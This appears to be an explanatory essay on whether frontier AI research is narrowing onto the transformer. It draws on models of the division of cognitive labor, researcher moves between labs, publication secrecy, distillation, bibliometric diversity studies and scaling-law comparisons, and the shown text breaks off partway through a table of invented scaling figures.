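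The desire for credit can bring the chemists most of the way there. Suppose the first chemist to find the structure gets all the credit, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be first. With all ten on crystallography, each has a 5.7% chance of the credit. A chemist who switched to models would have a 7.8% chance, and a second would then gain by switching too. After that, no one gains by switching, which leaves eight on crystallography, two on models, and a 68% chance that someone finds the structure. Kitcher argues that, for this reason, self-interested scientists may divide their work better than high-minded ones. Michael Strevens makes a similar case for the priority rule, the custom of giving credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

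In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later looked at how this could fail. He notes that if scientists are biased toward one research program, competition for credit may dampen the bias, but more of them will still join the program than it deserves. In the example, if everyone thought the ceiling for model-building was 0.15 when it was really 0.3, nobody would leave crystallography.

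Seeking credit also distributes researchers badly when an approach needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers methods that progress slowly until enough workers have joined. Suppose each method needs five of the ten chemists to reach its full potential, with the same ceilings as before. An even split would raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%. But a chemist who left crystallography without the others would cut their own chance of credit from 6% to about 3%, so nobody wants to go first. New AI architectures may have this problem, since one researcher can't build the software, tune the training and pay for a large run. A founder or lab director can avoid it by moving a whole team at once.

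To avoid crowded approaches, researchers also need to know what others are working on, and AI labs keep much of their work secret. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticize Kitcher's and Strevens's models and offer a different one (Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*). In their 2009 paper, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists explore a landscape whose points are research approaches with different payoffs. Mavericks, who prefer untried approaches, make followers more productive, and in many fields a mixture of the two works best. On this view, an industry with many followers can still search well as long as some mavericks remain.

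*Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) finds that citations only sometimes encourage scientists to start new fields, because founders collect them only if the field turns out well. Isolation can do more to encourage unfashionable research. By the late 1960s, many particle physicists had given up quantum field theory for a fashionable rival, the bootstrap model. A group in the Soviet Union, isolated from this trend, kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model of particle physics. This is a single success, and it doesn't account for the isolated groups whose ideas failed.

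Commercial labs probably get less of this benefit than universities do. A company that comes second with a good model can still sell it, so it has less to lose by taking the same approach as its rivals than a scientist racing for priority would. Researchers at secretive labs can also miss out on public credit for an unusual idea, even when it works.

### Testimony from inside the labs

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on the research that led to its o1 reasoning model. He announced on January 5, 2026 that he was leaving. In a podcast interview a few days later, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he said that high-risk research had become hard to do at OpenAI and that the large AI companies had grown conservative.

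The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes the views of Tworek, the former OpenAI researcher. He says labs compete so fiercely for the best model that they must constantly show strength to keep users and justify the cost of their chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes research across teams difficult. Pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs, so they look for short-term wins. He also thinks the major labs are all refining the same transformer technology, and that most users can't tell the best models apart.

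The first and last of these reasons fit the models of relative performance and reputation, though high pay could also have the opposite effect by making people rich enough to take risks. The Decoder makes a related point about OpenAI's reported decision to drop a holding period for new employees' shares, which could leave those employees freer to pursue unpopular ideas. Separately, rigid teams could block an unusual project even if everyone involved wanted to try it.

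Some of Tworek's account supports the labs' strategy. He accepts that scaling transformers works and still expects artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by about 2029. He praises Anthropic for its focus and execution with less computing power and a smaller team, and he attributes Google's recovery partly to OpenAI's mistakes. A lab director could reasonably conclude that executing the shared approach well matters more than choosing a different one. But Tworek thinks reinforcement learning has proved less powerful than he first believed, and that models still need a way to keep learning as they are used.

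Tworek has since founded a company, Core Automation, and other prominent advocates of new directions also have companies that need funding. The Decoder suggests that his views would suit Safe Superintelligence, the company of his former boss Ilya Sutskever, or Yann LeCun's new startup. People raising money for such companies benefit if investors believe that the big labs are missing something. Dissatisfied researchers are also likely to be overrepresented in these accounts, because those who are content with a lab's direction have less reason to leave and explain why.

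Tworek's account is still useful evidence about how decisions are made. He spent almost seven years at OpenAI and could see which kinds of work were hard to pursue there, though he knows its rivals mostly from outside. He left a well-paid job, which suggests that he means what he says. His account doesn't show that the projects he wanted would have succeeded, or that OpenAI was wrong to prefer others. Records of what labs tried, what they rejected and why would be much better evidence, but the people who hold them work for the labs.

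## How staff moves, publications and leaks spread ideas between labs

AI labs know more about each other than the firms in the cascade models, which see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Researchers change employers, publish papers and talk to friends at rival companies, and developers can download some competing models or train on the answers that others produce. These channels carry different kinds of knowledge at very different speeds.

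### Hiring

Researchers who change jobs may not take code or documents with them, but they remember what worked and what didn't. Much of the skill in training large models is never published. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese profile of transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, recounts his view that an improvement that helps a small model may fail in the largest runs, and that tricks that help separately may not work together. Labs rarely publish which ideas failed, but someone who has watched such runs can tell a new employer.

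Most of the leading US labs are based in California, where employers can do little to stop staff from joining a rival. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids non-compete agreements in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. *Section 16600.5* of the same code makes these agreements unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, and an employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. Google DeepMind, based in London, reportedly holds some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025). That may be long enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

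In California, a lab mostly has to outbid its rivals to keep people. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Meta's reported packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes more, according to Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). OODAloop reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) counts thirteen researchers who joined Meta from other frontier labs in June 2025 alone. They included all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office, who could keep working together at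 Meta.

New labs are vulnerable to the same pressure. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, which they had founded with OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, and others. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion six months earlier, but Kahn and Goldman suggest that it still couldn't match the cash, less risky stock or chip supply at established labs. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures were mostly about money. By August, Zoph was moving again, to Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). The January returns took knowledge back to OpenAI and weakened a company that might have pursued its own research directions.

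Shazeer's own move is harder to interpret. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him and some colleagues back from his startup, Character.AI, and to license the startup's technology non-exclusively, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. He helped lead Gemini for less than two years, then left in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that two days after his announcement, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Shazeer knows how Google builds its flagship model, so his arrival could make OpenAI's models more like Gemini. Huxiu instead sees the appointment as a search for a successor to the transformer. His job title is consistent with either reading, and both could be true.

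The best data on staff moves between labs come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

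These ratios partly reflect growth, since a company that doubles its staff every year will hire far more people than it loses. Comparing moves between pairs of companies partly avoids that problem. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and about eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse, according to Fortune. Anthropic has therefore probably learned more from its rivals' former staff than they have learned from its own. By contrast, 24 of the 41 moves in Keenable's count were to Meta, but the count includes only moves that the press reported, so it overrepresents famous people and high-profile poaching.

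### Papers and open-weight models

A paper reaches every lab on the same day and can include enough detail for others to repeat the work. The transformer spread this way. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on it.

Google has since become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions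 threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

Restricting publication may cause researchers to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind lost staff as it tightened its publication rules, which made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to publish. But the departures also coincided with Google's turn toward products and very large offers from rivals, so it is hard to know how much the rules contributed. If they did contribute, Google delayed publishing some ideas but drove people who knew them to its competitors.

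The supply of open research from universities is also shrinking. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, describes professors leaving leading US universities for closed labs in 2026, mainly because the labs have far more computing power. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join the labs while on leave to stay there.

An open-weight release, which anyone can download and run, reveals a model's architecture immediately, but not its training data and usually not its training code. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In July 2025 its rival Moonshot released Kimi K2, whose technical report describes a similar design, with the same kind of attention but 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer instead of 256. Moonshot could start from a design it knew would work at large scale, which is efficient but also makes the two companies' architectures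 nearly the same.

### Distillation

A developer can distill a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This passes on abilities and habits, including some mistakes, but doesn't reveal the rival's architecture or training method. Distillation can therefore make two labs' products more alike without making their research approaches more alike. A lab with an unusual architecture could use it to catch up.

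Training a model on another model's answers can be much cheaper than rediscovering an ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of teaching mathematical reasoning to a 32-billion-parameter model. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on a competition for strong high school students. A model of the same size trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model scored 73%.

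Labs can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, limiting or banning suspicious accounts, and forbidding it in their terms of use, but these measures have not stopped it. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes a US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several factors. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

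### Conversations, leaks and lawsuits

Informal talk leaves few records, so nobody knows how much it spreads ideas between labs, though studies of older industries suggest it could be a lot. Eric von Hippel, in *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly gave each other technical advice and expected favors in return. Such advice can pass between labs within a day, and it can convey a failure as easily as a success. Confidentiality agreements forbid much of it, but they are hard to enforce in private conversation.

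Leaks to the press usually reveal that a project exists without explaining how it works. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q\* that could solve some mathematical problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, almost ten months later, before any rival had released an equivalent. Accidental releases can be more detailed. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had mistakenly published the source code of its AI coding tool, days after accidentally revealing the upcoming Mythos model. Competitors could study how the tool was built, but they would have learned little about how Anthropic trains the models the tool uses.

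Trade-secret law has deterred the copying of files more than the sharing of experience. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged any theft or that the employees used stolen secrets after they arrived (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026). xAI revised its complaint and lost again in June, when Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She said that continuing would be "futile" and dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade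 secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

A researcher who takes documents runs a much greater legal risk than one who only remembers which experiments failed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China and of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, which he called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

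### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of how quickly a secret method spreads, because the company revealed the basic idea and withheld nearly everything else. In September 2024 it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason step by step before answering, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

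| Date | Release | What outsiders received | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Access to the model, with summaries of its reasoning | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | Access to the model, with its reasoning | 69 |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | Weights | 77 |
| December 19, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Access to the model, with its reasoning | 98 |
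| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and a paper on the method | 130 |
| January 24, 2025 | TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley | Code for a small replication | 134 |

Rivals took about ten weeks to show similar behavior and a little over four months to publish a recipe. The recipe then spread within days. The Berkeley group reproduced the basic effect for less than $30, in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle.

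Most of the techniques needed to copy o1 were already public. DeepSeek had described its version of reinforcement learning seven months before o1 appeared. The o1 announcement showed that a large investment in such training would produce results. As with the transistor, knowing that it could be done was a large part of what others needed. Labs would presumably have taken longer to copy an idea that required new chips or a new architecture.

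Distillation may also have shortened the lag between labs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek has said that any OpenAI outputs in the data for R1's underlying model came from ordinary web pages. Huang and colleagues (2024) showed how easy distillation was in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*. They trained an existing model on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1, and the resulting model outscored o1-preview on a mathematics competition.

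Newer estimates also put the lag at months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In early 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two figures compare different models over different periods, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In September 2026, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* described the same pattern, in which a new American model takes the lead every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind.

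All these figures measure when rivals reach similar performance, which can differ from when they learn an idea. A lab can catch up using a different method, or know about a method for months before it has enough chips to use it.

### Whether secrecy widens the search

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found that faster sharing can lead a community to the wrong answer. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new method that may be better or worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method that currently looks better. They then update their beliefs with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Results from the old method provide no evidence about the new one, so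 once everyone has given up on the new method, they get no more evidence that could change their minds.

Zollman compared networks of scientists. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbors, while in a complete network each sees everyone's results. Complete networks reached agreement fastest, but they were more likely than cycles to abandon the better method.

Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, and four scientists each start out 70% confident of this. Each success with the new method multiplies a scientist's odds that the rate is 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once a scientist has seen three more failures than successes, their confidence falls to 41% and they return to the old method. Each scientist has a (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, chance of ever reaching that point.

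If the four scientists pool every result as it arrives, they share a single tally, so there is a 30% chance that they all abandon the better method. If they work in isolation, the chance that all four abandon it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, but each scientist still has a 30% chance of abandoning it and can't learn from the others' results. A sparse network can avoid both problems. Misleading results spread slowly through it, so someone usually keeps testing the better method, and that person's good results can later bring the others back.

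Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applied a similar model to the dispute over peptic ulcers, but with scientists who were uncertain about both methods. He found that stubbornness could protect a community in the same way as limited communication, because scientists with strong initial beliefs keep working on an idea after a few bad results. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they kept disagreeing instead of settling on the better method. A community needs enough diversity to test the options properly before it agrees on one.

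Later work has narrowed the finding. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, the two methods are almost equally good, or each round produces little data. Otherwise, sharing more is at least as good. In the example above, if the scientists checked their pooled tally only after every 100 tests, their chance of wrongly giving up would fall from 30% to about 1%. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) found that the effect of communication varied greatly with how the simulated scientists interacted and chose between theories.

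Frontier AI looks like one of the hard cases, because there are few labs, full-scale experiments are rare, and a new architecture may be only slightly better than a well-tuned transformer. But unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, companies don't share failures as readily as successes, and encouraging early results for an alternative may also stay inside one company.

When labs don't share their failures, they repeat each other's experiments, though some of this repetition is useful. Suppose a small-scale test wrongly rejects a good architecture 30% of the time. If one lab runs the test and the others trust the result, the idea has a 30% chance of being dropped everywhere. If three labs unknowingly run separate tests, the chance that all three reject it is under 3%. When the architecture is bad, two of the three tests are unnecessary. The benefit also depends on the labs making different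 mistakes, which they may not do if they all use the same benchmarks and training methods developed for transformers.

OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained o1, so outsiders tried several methods, including searching through trees of possible solutions and training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that neither of these had worked well in its own attempts, but that simple rewards for correct final answers had. Moonshot published a similarly simple method on the same day, and many other developers soon adopted the idea. The secrecy had produced real variety, but that variety lasted about four months and was limited to ways of improving a transformer's reasoning, none of which required replacing the transformer.

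Secrecy probably adds more variety to the labs' implementations than to their approaches, because it hides the details of a method but not which approach succeeded. It also deprives universities and small companies of results that could help them test alternatives. Some secrets still spread through hiring. If a new recruit reports that a rival tried an unusual architecture and dropped it, the lab may avoid an expensive mistake, or it may skip a second test that would have shown the rival was wrong to drop it.

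## How concentrated AI research is, measured in papers and people

Published papers are the fullest public record of what AI researchers work on, although secretive labs leave much of their work unpublished. Papers about language models have multiplied since 2022, and computer science papers as a whole have become more alike. It is less clear whether AI research itself has narrowed, because researchers measure diversity in different ways and often look at the range of topics, which can differ from the range of approaches.

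### Ways to measure diversity

Shannon entropy, which Arora and colleagues applied to drug projects, also works for research topics. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, with 25 each on language, vision, speech and robotics. Its entropy is

−4 × 0.25 ln 0.25 = 1.39

Some years later, 70% of the papers are about language and 10% are about each of the other topics:

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.94

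Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally popular topics, which falls from 4 to about 2.6.

Entropy depends only on each category's share of papers. If the field had grown to 1,000 papers a year, the number of robotics papers would have risen from 25 to 100 even though diversity fell. Entropy also depends on how papers are categorized. If every paper in the example used a transformer, the entropy of architectures would be zero in both years. Conversely, papers on a single topic, such as language models, can test very different architectures.

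Entropy also doesn't account for how different the topics are from each other. The Rao-Stirling index does, because it is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Four equally popular topics score 0.75 if they are unrelated (a distance of 1 between each pair) but only 0.15 if they are closely related (a distance of 0.2).

A third method compares the terms that papers use, so it needs no list of topics. A program calculates what share of each paper's vocabulary each term makes up, then uses these shares to measure the distance between pairs of papers. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average distance over many random pairs shows how varied the collection is.

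### Has the field narrowed?

Concern that AI research is narrowing predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020, and used a program to sort their contents into more than 550 topics. Diversity, measured by entropy and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread to new uses, then stopped rising around 2017. This is more a plateau than a narrowing, although diversity declined in some of their robustness checks.

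They also found that papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than other papers, on every measure, in comparisons of random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, and did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics. The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Only five of 18 regressions that account for how many papers an organization published show a statistically significant difference between companies and other institutions. Some elite universities, including MIT and Stanford, looked about as narrow as Google and Microsoft.

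A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more years but a wider field. Bekkerman and colleagues compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including about 440,000 in computer science. For each field and year, they averaged the distance between the scientific terms in 100,000 random pairs of papers. In computer science the average fell by 0.016 over the decade, in almost a straight line, while it hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The fall is small because two random papers share so few terms that typical distances are around 0.98, which leaves little room for change. The researchers were looking for effects of AI writing tools, but this trend began years before those tools were common and slowed slightly after 2022.

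Some of the convergence is clearly in subject matter. "Large language models" was not among the 1,000 most common terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025, while "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st. But some of it may come from how people write papers. Health and life science papers also seemed to be converging, but most of that convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms, such as those in licensing notices. They describe no such filter for computer science, where "neural information processing systems", part of the name of the NeurIPS conference, rose from 107th to 15th. Researchers who cite the same conferences would look more alike by this measure even if their ideas were unrelated.

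The growth of AI within computer science could also produce the trend on its own. If AI's share of computer science papers rose from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%, and the average distance would fall even if AI research was as varied as before. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree about 2015 to 2017, when Klinger and colleagues found AI research broadening and Bekkerman and colleagues found computer science converging. AI research could have become more varied while also taking up a larger share of computer science.

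### Sudden shifts between topics

Paper counts by topic change much more abruptly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The table gives some of its counts, with shares calculated from the 19,800 papers collected for 2025.

| Topic | Earlier count | Papers in 2025 | Share of 2025 papers |
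|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Under 340 in 2022 | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models | About 128 in 2022 | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 138 in 2017 | 1,202 | 6% |
| State-space models | 3 in 2023 | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models | 4 in 2023 | 40 | 0.2% |

Khanbayov and Kurban contrast the sudden rise of language and diffusion models with the steady growth of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning already had a 5.6% share of papers in 2017, and its paper count then grew little faster than the total accepted by the conferences, which was eight times as high in 2025 as in 2017.

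State-space models are one of the main alternatives to attention, and world models are central to several proposals for going beyond language models, but each label appears on only about one paper in 500. The true shares are probably higher, because researchers also use other names for these ideas. The first three rows combine related labels, but the last two seem to count only one label each.

Some older topics survived. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, researchers kept publishing many papers on optimization, the theory of generalization and neural networks for graphs, even as those topics' shares fell. At ACL, a conference on language, newer topics came closer to replacing older ones. The number of machine translation papers peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, although the conference has grown several times over. A large, general field can apparently sustain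 more of its old lines of research than a specialized one, though many of the NeurIPS papers on older topics may still study or use transformers.

Rapid growth in a small topic is only a weak sign that it will take off. Khanbayov and Kurban screened topics by how new they were, how fast they were growing and how many conferences they had reached. In a test on 223 topics from 2022, 71 passed the screen, but only 19 of those had at least tripled by 2025. Another 11 topics at least tripled despite failing the screen. State-space models and world models both passed in 2025, so based on this record each has perhaps a one-in-four chance of a similar surge.

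These jumps are compatible with the straight line that Bekkerman and colleagues found. Someone who moved from neural translation in 2019 to language models in 2025 would have changed topic but kept much of their vocabulary, so the new label can spread suddenly even though the texts converge slowly.

### How many papers are about language models?

The share of AI papers that concern large language models depends heavily on how researchers identify them. Khanbayov and Kurban attached the exact label "large language models" to 447 of 4,547 papers at ACL in 2025, or about 10%. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, instead used a language model to identify relevant papers from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences. They counted more than 60% of 2024 papers at ACL and similar conferences as related to large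 language models, compared with around 20% at the main machine learning conferences and about 10% in computer vision. Across all 77 conferences, the number of such papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024.

The broader count better shows where attention has gone, but it covers very different kinds of work. Xia and colleagues found papers about prompts and ethics at a human-computer interaction conference. At the machine learning conferences, many papers tried to make transformers more efficient, for example by compressing them. Those papers improve implementations of the approach frontier labs already share. A paper that replaced the transformer with a recurrent language model would also count as language-model research, although it would make the field's approaches more diverse.

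None of these studies counts how many researchers work on transformers. A count based on language-model papers would include some researchers who study alternatives and miss many who use transformers for images, speech or biology. A better survey would classify papers by the architecture they build on, and separate those that propose changes to it from those that use it unchanged.

### Separate communities, shared methods

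Researchers can share an architecture without following each other's work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traced links among 32,559 papers on language, machine learning and computer vision. In citations from 2022 to 2024, each field cited itself 2 to 2.3 times as often as it would have if authors had ignored field boundaries. In a second network, based partly on text similarity, the figures were 2.1 to 2.7. Vision papers cited language papers at about a tenth of the expected rate.

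Khanbayov and Kurban stress the opposite trend, the spread of language-model methods into vision research, which they say transformers and their visual variants made possible. But the exchange was still limited in 2025. By their count, about 70 of the 2,862 papers at CVPR, a leading vision conference, were labeled "vision-language models" that year. The separation between the two communities probably helps each keep its own problems and standards of evidence, but it offers little protection against a weakness in the transformer if both build on it.

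The two studies also give different impressions of research on learned models of the world. Khanbayov and Kurban found a tenfold rise in papers labeled "world model" between 2023 and 2025. Muntakim and colleagues found that one of the fastest-shrinking groups of papers was typified by model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a learned model of its environment. That group was about a third smaller in 2022–2024 than in the previous three years. The studies cover different periods and use different methods, but some of the apparent growth may come from papers using a new name for an old idea.

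### Companies and universities

In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found that academic institutions still produced the most AI preprints, even as the number they collected grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among individual institutions, Xia and colleagues ranked Google first or second in language-model papers every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang had moved to the top of the ranking. They attribute the change to growing academic capacity. Labs were also becoming more secretive at the time, so the change doesn't show that companies were doing less research.

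Collaboration between companies and universities looks common or rare depending on the comparison. Klinger and colleagues found that 60% of company papers also had a university author. Maganur and Kejriwal found less collaboration than random mixing of authors would produce. Both can be true because there are so many academics. If one author in ten worked for a company and teams of five formed at random, almost every paper with a company author would also have an academic one.

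Companies have more influence than their share of papers suggests. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company received about twice as many citations on average, and a clear advantage remained after they accounted for topic and year. The top companies also worked mostly with elite universities, whose research was already relatively narrow. Citation counts can't establish whether companies steered the field or were good at choosing subjects that were about to become popular.

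Papers are an even poorer guide to who has the means to train large models, because a paper that needed one computer counts as much as one that needed thousands of chips. By contrast, four companies account for about half of the 2025 models on Stanford HAI's list of notable models. Zeki Data's talent sample covers only ten companies, so calculating their share of talent would require a comparable count for the whole field. Even with thousands of academics exploring unusual ideas, AI research could still be a monoculture at the scale where only a few companies can afford to experiment.

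### Who changed direction when deep learning arrived

AI's last major change of approach began in late 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognizing images by a wide margin. Deep learning soon displaced older statistical methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examines how researchers responded to this shift. It follows 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another major machine learning conference, in the ten years before AlexNet. For each year through 2022, it scores how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

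Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more, but their papers were cited less. After 2012, a similarity score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The difference in citations was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. It shrank by only about a fifth when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, so the declining popularity of old subjects doesn't explain most of it.

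The most prolific researchers, and those in large teams that had long worked together, changed direction the least. They may have had good reason, since they would have published fewer papers if they had changed more. Most people changed moderately, with about 60% of the yearly scores after 2012 falling between 25 and 50.

These are associations, and one of the study's own checks weakens the citation result. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researchers published an average of 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was about one percentile point and could easily be chance. The number of people in the sample who published at the two conferences also fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and those who left tended to be less productive and less cited. The similarity score measures only how far people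 moved, so a researcher who took up an obscure new method would score the same as one who joined the shift to deep learning.

If the pattern holds, the most productive transformer researchers will be slow to adopt a successor, even after it begins to attract citations. In 2012 a small group could demonstrate a breakthrough with two consumer graphics cards, and its rivals could check the result themselves. Researchers proposing a successor to the transformer would need results at a much larger scale to persuade their peers.

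## Why a new approach is hard to judge without frontier-scale computing

No lab can test every promising idea at full scale, so labs test most of them in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. This works fairly well for small changes to the transformer, but a design that would replace it is much harder to judge. Small tests can rank two designs in the wrong order, and they favor whichever one better fits existing chips, software and engineers' experience. A full-scale test would give stronger evidence, but few companies can pay for one.

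### Scaling curves that cross

To compare two architectures, a lab trains several models of each kind, from tiny to moderately large, and fits a scaling law to each series. It then extends both curves to the size of run it is considering. The reducible error, the part that more computing can remove, usually falls as a power of the computing used. It falls faster when the exponent is larger, so an architecture that does worse in small runs can do better in large ones.

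Take an invented example in which C is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of 10^18. The reducible errors are

incumbent: 2.0·C^(−0.05)

newcomer: 2.4·C^(−0.06)

| Operations | Incumbent's error | Newcomer's error | Newcomer compared with incumbent | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.78 | 2.09 | 17% worse | $22 |
| 10^21 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 12% worse | $2,200 |
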